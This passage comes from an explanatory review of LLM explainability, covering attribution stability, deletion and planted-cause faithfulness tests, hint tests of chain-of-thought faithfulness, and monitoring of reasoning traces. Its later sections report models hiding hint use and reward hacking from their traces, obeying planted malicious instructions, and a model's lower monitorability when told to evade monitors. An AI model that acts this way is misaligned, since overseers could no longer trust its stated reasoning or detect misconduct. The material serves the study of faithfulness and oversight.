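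*AgentSHAP* (2025) also found stable results with a few distinct pieces. It scores the tools that a language-model agent can use, such as a calculator or a stock price lookup. With three tools available, the expected tool ranked first in all three runs of each of nine prompts. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.945, but this measure stays high when one tool's score is much larger than the rest, even if the other tools swap ranks.

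### Rewording and re-splitting the prompt

Researchers test stability by changing the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter and comparing the top-ranked words before and after. The Jaccard index measures the overlap by dividing the number of words in both lists by the number in either. Two lists of five words that share four score 4/6, or 0.67.

Dehghani and colleagues added an irrelevant token to the end of ten prompts. The average Jaccard index for the important tokens was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Some of this change may not come from the extra token, since the scores also varied when the prompt stayed the same.

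More recent results show greater stability. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) made small changes to texts from three classification datasets and scored words by removing them one at a time. The Jaccard index for the top five words was about 0.85 for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, compared with 0.62 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa, a related model. An average near 0.85 is roughly what you would get if half of the pairs of lists matched completely and the other half differed by one word. On long film reviews, BERT's index fell to 0.49, while Qwen's stayed at 0.86. For BERT, LIME was slightly less stable than removing one word at a time, perhaps because LIME also chooses its altered texts at random. The models were classifying texts, so these results may not apply to long replies.

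*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts for GPT-2, and compared explanations only when the output stayed the same. Scores computed by removing pieces of the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.81 across versions. The paper treats any change in the scores as instability in the explanation, because the output didn't change. But a model can reach the same output in a different way. For example, if a prompt repeats a fact, the model may start using the second copy, and an accurate explanation should then change.

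Splitting the same prompt differently can change its Shapley values. Take the invented model that rejects a loan only if the file contains both sentence A, about missed payments, and sentence B, about a court judgment. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the engineer splits sentence A into two halves, and the model rejects the loan only if all three pieces are present, each piece scores one third. The halves of sentence A total 0.67, so it now seems twice as important as sentence B, although neither the file nor the model has changed. Both sets of scores are exact, so more computation can't reconcile them. Two explanations are comparable only if the engineer split the prompt the same way for both.

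### New model versions

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each classification task, changing only the random seed. They selected copies with similar accuracy, then selected texts that all of these copies labelled the same way. The explanation method uses the network's internals and is deterministic, so differences between explanations came from training.

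In the simplest task, one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James". The copies' explanations were almost perfectly correlated. When a random word replaced "James", the copies could recognise the second class only by the absence of "John", and the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. An attribution can score only the words that are present, so it can't score the missing "John". The same problem arises when a lender's model rejects a file because it contains no proof of income.

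Explanations were also more stable for astrophysics and mathematics abstracts than for news and opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts' distinctive vocabulary is the reason, though the articles were also longer and in French.

Caraker and colleagues had found that correlated columns swap ranks when a model is retrained, and they ran a smaller test on text. They made ten versions of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, by adding slight random noise to its attention weights, then ranked tokens by how much attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. "Extremely" and "poor" changed order half the time. Adding noise only roughly imitates retraining, and the attention a word receives is not the same as the effect of removing it.

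As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many equally good models that training could have produced. This becomes a practical problem when a provider replaces the model, because the new release may differ in much more than its random seed. If a customer complains about a refused loan six months later, running the tool on the new version won't show why the old one refused it. The deployer therefore needs to compute the explanation while the old version is still available, and record which version it describes.

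### Stable but wrong

Calling the model more times reduces random variation in a method's estimate, but it doesn't correct a method that estimates the wrong thing. In the invented loan letter, comparing the wording of replies made the instruction to write formally look more important than the missed payments. If the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, the applicant would get that misleading explanation on every run.

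A piece can also score consistently high because the prompt makes no sense without it. In an example from *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, the user's question got 0.92 of the credit and the three supplied passages got 0.08 between them. Removing the question will disrupt almost any answer, so these scores are little help in identifying which passage the model used. The paper proposes RISE, a method that credits a piece only for information the rest of the prompt doesn't provide. RISE gave the passages 0.72 and the question about zero, which is odd too, because the passages don't determine what the user asked. Its rankings were also much less stable, with a correlation of 0.31. The paper defends this instability as a result of moving credit away from repeated text.

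Tools can gain stability by removing their own randomness. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to predict Shapley values directly. It takes less than 0.05 seconds per text and always gives the same scores for the same text, so it also repeats any error on every run. In a test they reported, its scores were more faithful than those of Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions, but less faithful than those of slower methods.

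Such errors can be hard to spot, as the finance results show. Chen and Guo consider the high scores for credit and market risk reasonable partly because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. But ChatGPT-5.2 came out after the collapse and may have identified the bank from its report. Part of each score could then reflect what the model learned about the bank in training rather than the risks described under that heading. Running the calculation another 30 times wouldn't reveal this, but removing the bank's name and other identifying details might.

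## How is faithfulness tested?

Since a stable explanation can still be wrong, researchers test faithfulness separately. They remove parts of the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

### Deletion and retention tests

The standard tests start from a ranking of the pieces and an output score, such as the share of a model's replies that refuse a loan.

1. **Deletion.** Remove the top-ranked pieces and run the model again. If they mattered, the score should fall a lot.
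2. **Retention.** Keep only the top-ranked pieces. If they were enough, the score should barely fall.
3. **Deletion curve.** Remove the pieces one after another, starting from the top, and measure the area under the curve of scores. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the area is small.

Let $N$ be all the pieces, $R$ the top-ranked ones and $v$ the output score. The results of the deletion and retention tests are called comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

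$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good, but so is *low* sufficiency, despite the name. Both scores depend on how many pieces are in $R$. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows DeYoung and colleagues' original definitions and averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For a prompt of 15 sentences, applying these percentages to sentences and rounding up would give tests with one, two, three and eight sentences.

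If $R_k$ is the top $k$ of $n$ pieces, the area under the deletion curve is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{v(N \setminus R_{k-1}) + v(N \setminus R_k)}{2}$$

Suppose a loan file has four sentences, about missed payments, a court judgment, the applicant's job and the applicant's address. These invented figures are the share of replies that refuse the loan:

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All |
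|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, judgment, job, address | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Address, job, judgment, payments | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

If an attribution ranks the payments and the judgment highest, its comprehensiveness is 0.70, because removing those two sentences lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20. Its sufficiency is 0.05, because keeping only those two sentences lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85. The area under the curve is about 0.36 for this ranking and 0.70 for the reverse.

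When the output is free text, the engineer also has to decide what counts as keeping the reply. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain one sentence of the reply at a time, $y_T$. The model writes one new reply from the selected prompt sentences $x_S$ and another from the rest of the prompt. A function $F$ measures how well each new reply preserves the original sentence:

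$$S = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T), \qquad C = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \text{gap} = S - C$$

Rezaee and colleagues call $S$ sufficiency and $C$ comprehensiveness, but they reverse the usual convention, so a high $S$ and a low $C$ are good. When both conventions use the same output score, the gap equals the usual comprehensiveness minus the usual sufficiency. In the loan example, the gap is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65.

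$F$ has three versions. One estimates whether the new text implies the original sentence. Another finds the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original. The third calculates how probable the original sentence is after the shortened prompt, without generating a new reply. Its scale runs from 0 (no more probable than after an empty prompt) to 1 (as probable as after the full prompt).

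### A test on generated biographies

Rezaee and colleagues gave two small models facts from Wikipedia, one per sentence, and told them to write a biography using only those facts. They compared several ways of finding the facts behind a sentence of the biography:

- A version of LIME deleted whole sentences and compared the new biographies with the original sentence, using up to 1,000 calls per prompt.
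- ESCI, a network they had trained in advance, selected sentences without calling the model again.
- A word-matching program linked facts to sentences that shared names, numbers or other content words. It never consulted the model.

The table gives the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Implied by the new text | Closest in meaning | Probability of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
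| Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own ratings | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did much better than random choice on all three measures, which is evidence that it found sentences that affected the biography. But word matching did best by a wide margin on the third. A fact that shares its wording with the biography makes that wording more probable, so this measure favors methods that select sentences with copied words. The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. For Gemma 2 9B, Gemma's own ratings produced the largest gap on the first measure, at 0.289, against 0.250 for LIME.

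Another weakness of the gap is that an explanation that selected every sentence would do extremely well, because keeping the whole prompt preserves the reply and removing it leaves the model with no prompt. Rezaee and colleagues kept every sentence with a positive score, so different methods could select different numbers of sentences. A fairer comparison would have each method select the same number.

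The first measure's absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The new biographies still scored 0.53 without the sentences LIME had selected. Rezaee and colleagues suggest that models can fill in plausible text from memory. However, their measure has no neutral option between "implied" and "contradicted", so a biography that omits a fact can also score well above zero.

The open-ended questions had no list of facts to match. One person asked what would happen if they put the wrong fuel in a Nissan Versa. For one sentence of the answer, ESCI gave 0.88 of the credit to the words "fuel octane", while GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave those words none and gave 0.70 to the question itself. Agreement between such ratings measures plausibility, and Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to show which rating is right.

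### Circular tests

Suppose a tool deletes each sentence in turn and ranks the sentences by how far the output score falls. A researcher then tests the tool by deleting its top-ranked sentence and measuring the fall. If the ranking and the test use the same output score and involve no randomness, no other method can pick a sentence that causes a larger fall, because the tool has already tried every sentence and ranked the one with the largest fall first.

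Changing the removal rule can reverse the result of a faithfulness test. In the earlier loan example, a test that deleted "not" would confirm that the word was important, while a test that replaced it with "never" would indicate that it was not.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that even in linear models, which method scores best can depend on how the test changes the input. Suppose a model has weights of 3 and 1, and the input values are 1 and 5. If the test replaces a value with zero, the output changes by the weight times the value, which is 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second. If the test adds random noise instead, the typical change depends only on the weight, so the first feature matters more. Methods that multiply weights by values therefore score best when values are replaced with zero, while methods that report weights alone score best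 when noise is added.

Picard and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the methods' ranking depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. Testing the methods by adding important pixels to an empty image instead gave more stable rankings, but 80% of the score in that test came from images very unlike the training data.

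One remedy is to use several removal rules. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) reports separate results for deleting words and masking them. Changing the output score also helps. When Rezaee and colleagues compared their method with methods that use the model's internals, they scored only whether the new text implied the original sentence, because scoring by token probabilities would have favoured methods that use those probabilities. LIME still had an advantage because it deletes sentences, as the test did.

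Circular tests still have some value, because a tool that has tried some coalitions can fail to predict others. Sometimes the user also cares about deletion itself, for example when a company wants to know what its assistant would have written if a document had not appeared in the search results. A good result then supports that prediction, but not a general claim about how the model reasons.

The same caution applies when researchers use an attribution method as a training target. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models so that, according to LIME, their answers and explanations relied on the same words of the prompt. The improvement largely disappeared when measured with Kernel SHAP or a gradient-based method. They also used LIME and the gradient-based method to rank the same five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The two methods chose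 the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree equally well, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

Some comparisons don't test faithfulness at all. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, found that LIME had the best overall score among five explanation methods. Their "LLMs" were BERT and similar models, which labelled film reviews and tweets and wrote no text. The overall score combined four measures:

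- **Agreement with people.** LIME scored 0.97 on film reviews with the largest model, against 0.66 for SHAP. This measures plausibility. A list of emotional words could do well without ever consulting the model.
- **Robustness.** This is how little the scores change when the text changes slightly. The formula doesn't adjust for the size of the scores, so a method that gives every word a tiny score looks robust.
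- **Consistency.** This compares differences between models' explanations with differences between their attention weights. The method that displays attention weights scored 0.9999 every time, which is unsurprising because the test compares attention with itself.
- **Contrast between classes.** This rewards explanations that highlight different words for different labels, whether or not the model used those words.

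None of the four shows whether the highlighted words changed the prediction, so LIME's high score is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, even for these classifiers.

### Do language models break the tests?

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, argues that language models break all three. It is about the reasons models give for their own answers, but its objections also apply to attributions, because researchers test both by removing words.

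The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The paper's objection is that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Running each prompt many times addresses this. If the model refuses the loan in 45 of 50 runs with the full prompt and in 30 of 50 without the top-ranked sentence, the refusal rate falls by 0.30. That is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

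The paper also cites evidence that equally accurate models can have very different explanations. This is a serious problem for anyone who explains a large model by running a smaller one in its place, but much less so for a deletion test, which compares a model with itself.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Language models can change their answer because of a missing comma, so a change after deleting a sentence may have nothing to do with that sentence's content. As controls, the engineer can remove a comma, alter the spacing or delete a low-ranked sentence of similar length. If these changes move the refusal rate by 0.02, a fall of 0.30 after the original deletion is good evidence that the sentence's content mattered, but not if they move it by 0.25.

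The most damaging objection concerns the *linearity assumption*, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. When either the missed payments or the court judgment is enough for a refusal, deleting only one of them doesn't reveal its influence. Deleting both would, but the engineer has to know which sentences to combine.

An explanation that correctly points to a document can also fail the deletion test, because a model that used the document may give the same answer from memory without it. The paper treats an unchanged prediction as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Repeats and controls can't distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the document.

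Deletion tests are better at supporting an attribution than at refuting it. A large change in the output that holds up across repeated runs and controls is evidence that the deleted text mattered, provided the remaining text still makes sense. If the output doesn't change, that may only mean the model could reach the same answer another way.

### Planted causes

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the cause into the prompt themselves. For example, they might add the rule "If the client lives in Ohio, answer no" to a set of applications that the model would otherwise approve.

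1. Confirm that the model follows the rule. It should answer "no" for Ohio, and "yes" if the client lives in Texas or the rule is missing.
2. Run the attribution tool on the applications from Ohio.
3. Count how often the tool ranks the rule and the client's state above everything else.

Without the first step, the test couldn't establish that the planted rule caused the answer, because the model could have ignored the rule or refused for another reason. Changing "Ohio" to "Texas" keeps the sentence fluent, so the model isn't reacting to broken text. A correct explanation should include both the rule and the state, since the answer is "no" only when both are present.

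Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, built a test of this kind for seven small language models that choose from a list of options instead of writing text. The prompts contained routine clinical notes, which had less than a 2% probability of the label "immediate", and a rule that code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt" required that label. There were 300 cases, 50 each for:

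- a single code word
- a code word in different capitalisation
- a rule that any one of two or three words was enough
- a rule that required two words together
- words that nearly matched the code word but should not trigger the rule

The rules with two and three alternatives formed separate sets of 50.

Delaunay ran Kernel SHAP on both probabilities and log odds. When the model was nearly certain, log odds worked better for detecting that either of two words was enough. If removing one word lowers the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8, the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943, so the word's influence is easy to miss when looking at probabilities. Log odds worked less well when the rule required both words. They magnify differences between tiny probabilities. Going from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log odds, more than the 1.7 lost in the previous example.

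An auditor of a real system doesn't know which kind of rule the model follows, so relying on either output score alone is risky. Calculating both takes no extra calls to the model, and if they disagree, the auditor has reason to test the words in combination.

Delaunay also planted clinical signs in emergency notes, some of which contained an alarming but irrelevant detail. For the model with 0.8 billion parameters, about half of the top-ranked words (48% to 56%, depending on the method) were in the sentences with the clinical signs, compared with about a third for random rankings. For the larger models, the share was 51% to 58%. This is weaker evidence than a planted rule provides, because the models didn't have to rely on those signs.

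One note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and a model gave a 0.987 probability that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed that probability by less than 0.01, and ranking words by the size of this change put "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" in the top five. Kernel SHAP's top five were "slurred", "ambulance", "sudden", "emergency" and "droop". But across the notes, removing one word at a time found slightly more of the planted signs than SHAP did, despite doing clearly worse on deletion tests. A good result on one test is therefore not enough to show that a method is faithful.

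Attribution can also find additions more easily than omissions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used pairs of sentences with known differences in sentiment and scored the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. They then measured how well the scores separated the features affected by the change from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.792 when they inserted sentiment and 0.520 when they deleted it. So a tool that finds a planted rule may still miss a decision that depends on something absent from the file.

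For generated text, the closest equivalent is a test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which ContextCite reliably found malicious instructions hidden in documents. TokenSHAP did much worse at the opposite task, giving low scores to planted random words. Even a perfect score on planted instructions would leave some doubt about whether a tool can detect subtler influences, because an explicit command has a sharper effect than the tone of a long complaint or a faint bias about an applicant's name.

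### Where attribution has earned some trust

The best results come from short answers that a model bases on supplied text. A few sentences usually determine such an answer, and a person can read them to see whether they support it. A person can't check a judgement this way if it draws a little on every paragraph.

Sentences are also the safest pieces to remove, because most still make sense without the sentences around them. A short document has few enough sentences for a tool to try every combination.

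The output should also be fixed, either as the exact reply the customer received or as a label such as "refused". A label is better when the person wants the decision explained rather than the wording of the reply.

Finally, the deployer needs to test the tool on its own task. A tool that works on summaries of news articles may not work on loan files. A hospital whose assistant answers from a guideline could change a dose in test copies of the guideline to an unusual number, confirm that the answer changes too, and see whether the tool points to the altered sentence. An answer that repeats the unusual number is unlikely to come from the model's memory.

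The number of test cases matters too. If the tool finds the right sentence in 19 of 20 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval means its true success rate could still be as low as about 75%. If it succeeds in 50 of 50 cases, the lower limit is about 93%.

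## Can the model's stated reasoning be relied on instead?

An engineer who wants to know why a model refused a loan can ask it. That takes one call instead of hundreds, and the reply is in plain language. A *self-explanation* is the set of reasons a model gives when someone asks it to explain its output. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, write one for most questions.

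A trace and a self-explanation can look identical, but a trace can be part of the computation that produces the answer, while an explanation written after the refusal letter can't have affected the letter. A line in the trace such as "two missed payments, so high risk" changes the probabilities of everything after it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why long calculations have to pass through the trace. The network computes each token in a fixed number of layers, always in the same direction, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as written text. The trace therefore serves as working memory when a task takes more steps than the layers allow.

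### Explanations given afterwards

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of its own answer is not really an explanation. When a user asks for one, the model runs again and predicts likely text, as it does for any other prompt. A true explanation would have to refer to the weights, activations or training data behind the answer. If the model has no access to these, Sarkar concludes, its explanation cannot reflect them. A model that has just added two numbers may describe carrying the one, even if its internal computation worked differently. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt may change the answer, because the model has already read the request for an explanation, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism.

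Some information about how a model arrived at its answer may be available to it when it explains that answer, because its layers can draw on values they computed for earlier tokens. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will report the information correctly.

Sarkar also contrasts self-explanations with LIME and SHAP, which he considers grounded in the model's mechanism. But the only advantage of LIME and SHAP is that they test the model on altered inputs, and researchers can test self-explanations the same way.

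Before training models to make their answers and explanations rely on the same words, Admoni and colleagues measured how far apart the two were. They scored the words of a question for their influence on the answer and then for their influence on the later explanation. For two small Llama models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, the average rank correlation between these scores was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a gradient-based method. In one example, the model's answer "windy" depended on words such as "sails". Its best explanation relied on the same words, while its worst relied on "calm seas" instead. Low correlations are only weak evidence that the reasons are wrong, because an explanation is longer than an answer and may depend on more of the question even when its reasons are right.

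### The hint test

Researchers can test a trace more directly by planting a cause and checking whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

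If a hint tips a model toward answer C but its trace argues for C from physics alone, the trace has left out the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models were swayed by cues they never mentioned in their reasoning, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

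Chen and colleagues also studied *reward hacking*, in which a model learns during training to score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In this case, the models could do so by using the hints. Training made them use the hints more, but their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### Results from 2026

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. The rates now varied widely:

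| Model | Tested by | Traces that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young | 89.9% |

The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Traces mentioned the user's opinion in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer, but they mentioned a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer in only 35.5% of the cases where that hint had changed it.

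Part of the difference from 2025 may come from the measurement. Young had three automated methods classify the same 10,276 changed answers, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore be due more to the classification methods than to the models.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information, though a short answer may also omit it for lack of room. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Some commercial providers show customers only a summary of the trace, so a deployer may not be able to check whether the full trace mentions a hint.

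*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests why reasoning models might state their reasoning more faithfully than older models. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the stated reasoning contained. Developers of older models rewarded the whole reply, including any reasoning, for pleasing people. A model trained that way can learn to write reasoning that looks good, and at least one reward system gave higher scores to replies that supported the user's opinion.

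Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a deployed assistant also reads emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts with cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a user asks about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue is the user's political leaning, which appears either in the user's message or in text that a tool returns. In both places, it is either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

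Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention, requiring the trace to contain a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. For all 15 models, traces met this standard less often when the identical text came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Averaged over the models, answers followed the cue in 43% to 58% of cases in every condition, so the cues still worked when the traces didn't mention them.

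To find how often a cue has an unrecorded effect, Gema and colleagues multiply two rates:

$$\text{unrecorded effect} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those whose trace records it})$$

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those traces record it, then one answer in five (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follows the cue without recording it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 percentage points, sometimes in the wrong direction. The worse results for tools apply to a lender whose assistant looks up the applicant's file.

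### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace can omit a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is by changing the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One of their algebra questions gives the share of people who own a television as 30%, and the share of those who own at least four as 24%. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using what it had written.

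On other tasks the trace made little difference. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short at various points and asked the model for an answer. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time for algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time for three sets of school science questions, most of which the model could answer without any reasoning. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit came from the text, not just the extra computation.

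Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces for most tasks, and concluded that those traces were less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that the measure partly reflects accuracy and a preference for certain answer options. A model may give the same answer with and without a trace because it already knows the answer, or because it is weak and keeps choosing option A. An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the trace, as when it is given a document whose contents it already knows.

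Recent models show the same pattern. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on film-review sentiment and school maths. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. As with duplicate facts in a prompt, the test can miss a model's reliance on its reasoning when that reasoning contains two arguments that are each sufficient, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Both tasks are also easy for these models.

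Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use tests of this kind to defend traces against the hint test. They argue that a short text must leave out most of a computation spread across a whole network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. With three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful, but replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer for up to 60% of those, depending on the model and hint.

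They also generated 128 replies per question and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ replies that followed the hint also mention it, the probability is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For one model and the professor's hint, this came close to 0.9 with 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that single traces are merely incomplete. But the number has to rise with more traces if any of them mention the hint. If 10 of 100 traces mention it, a single trace drawn from the 100 has a 10% chance of doing so, and a set of 16 has an 84% chance of including at least one that does. A loan applicant sees one explanation of a decision, not the most complete of 16. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra traces barely raised the number.

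Their causal analysis found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write one-sided arguments for C, which then lead it to choose C. Such a trace describes steps that produced the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model favoured C to begin with.

### Catching misbehaviour

Korbak and colleagues argue that reasoning traces can be useful even when they are incomplete. A company can have a second program read them and flag signs of misbehaviour. When models have exploited a flaw in a test or obeyed malicious instructions on a website, their traces have often shown it, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that checks only the model's actions could miss these cases.

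Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal such things. A model may be unable to do a hard task without writing out its steps, so some of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text. Or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The second reason is less dependable, because training can weaken that tendency. Hint tests barely test the first, since a model needs no written steps to copy option C from a professor. A model that scores low on a hint test might therefore still reveal a plan for complicated fraud in its trace. Even on hard tasks, though, the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

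Suppose a lender's model relies on nationality in 1% of 100,000 loan decisions, and its traces mention this in 40% of those cases. A monitor of this kind flags those 400 decisions, plus one in every 1,000 of the others, which adds 99 false alarms. The 400 correct flags are ample evidence of a serious fault in the system. But the monitor misses the other 600 decisions that relied on nationality, which make up 0.6% of the 99,501 unflagged decisions, compared with 1% of all decisions. An unflagged trace is therefore poor evidence that nationality played no part in one person's refusal.

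Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure how well traces suit this purpose in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model rate whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. These ratings don't replace the hint test, because a trace that makes a full case for option C could score well on both even if a hint had led the model to choose C.

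OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as finding lower monitorability at most output lengths. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't measure how often an ordinary reply leaves out a reason.

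Models are also getting better at hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, which weakens the argument that they need to write it out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) names this as a threat but reports that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning traces. It leaves open whether the traces would stay more informative after further training.

How much a reasoning trace helps a monitor depends on the setting. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether other models had followed a user's preference. Reading the trace measurably helped when the preference was in the user's message, but not when it came from a tool.

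### Do the named factors matter?

A deployer may not need to know how the model reasoned. It may be enough to know whether the factors the model names really affect its decisions, and researchers at the bank BNY tested this without looking at any traces. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, gave models two tasks:

- **Advisor choice.** The model reads a client's profile with 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and recommends one of 13 financial advisors. There were 100 invented clients.
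- **Prompt risk.** The model rates the risk of a user's prompt from 1 to 5. Each of the 100 prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or requests for illegal advice.

Each time, the model also had to pick from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced it most, and rank them. Its instructions were to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome, and whether that factor alone would determine it. The models therefore had a fair description of what the test would measure.

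A factor is *necessary* if changing it changes the output, and *sufficient* if keeping it alone preserves the output. Let $y$ be the original decision of model $M$. For the necessity of a factor $f$, Pawar and colleagues changed only that factor, giving an input $x_{-f}$. In a client's profile they substituted a very different value, and in a prompt they deleted the passage. For sufficiency they did the reverse, keeping $f$ and removing the other factors, which gives $x_{+f}$. They kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request throughout. They sent each altered input three times and counted the $n$ valid replies:

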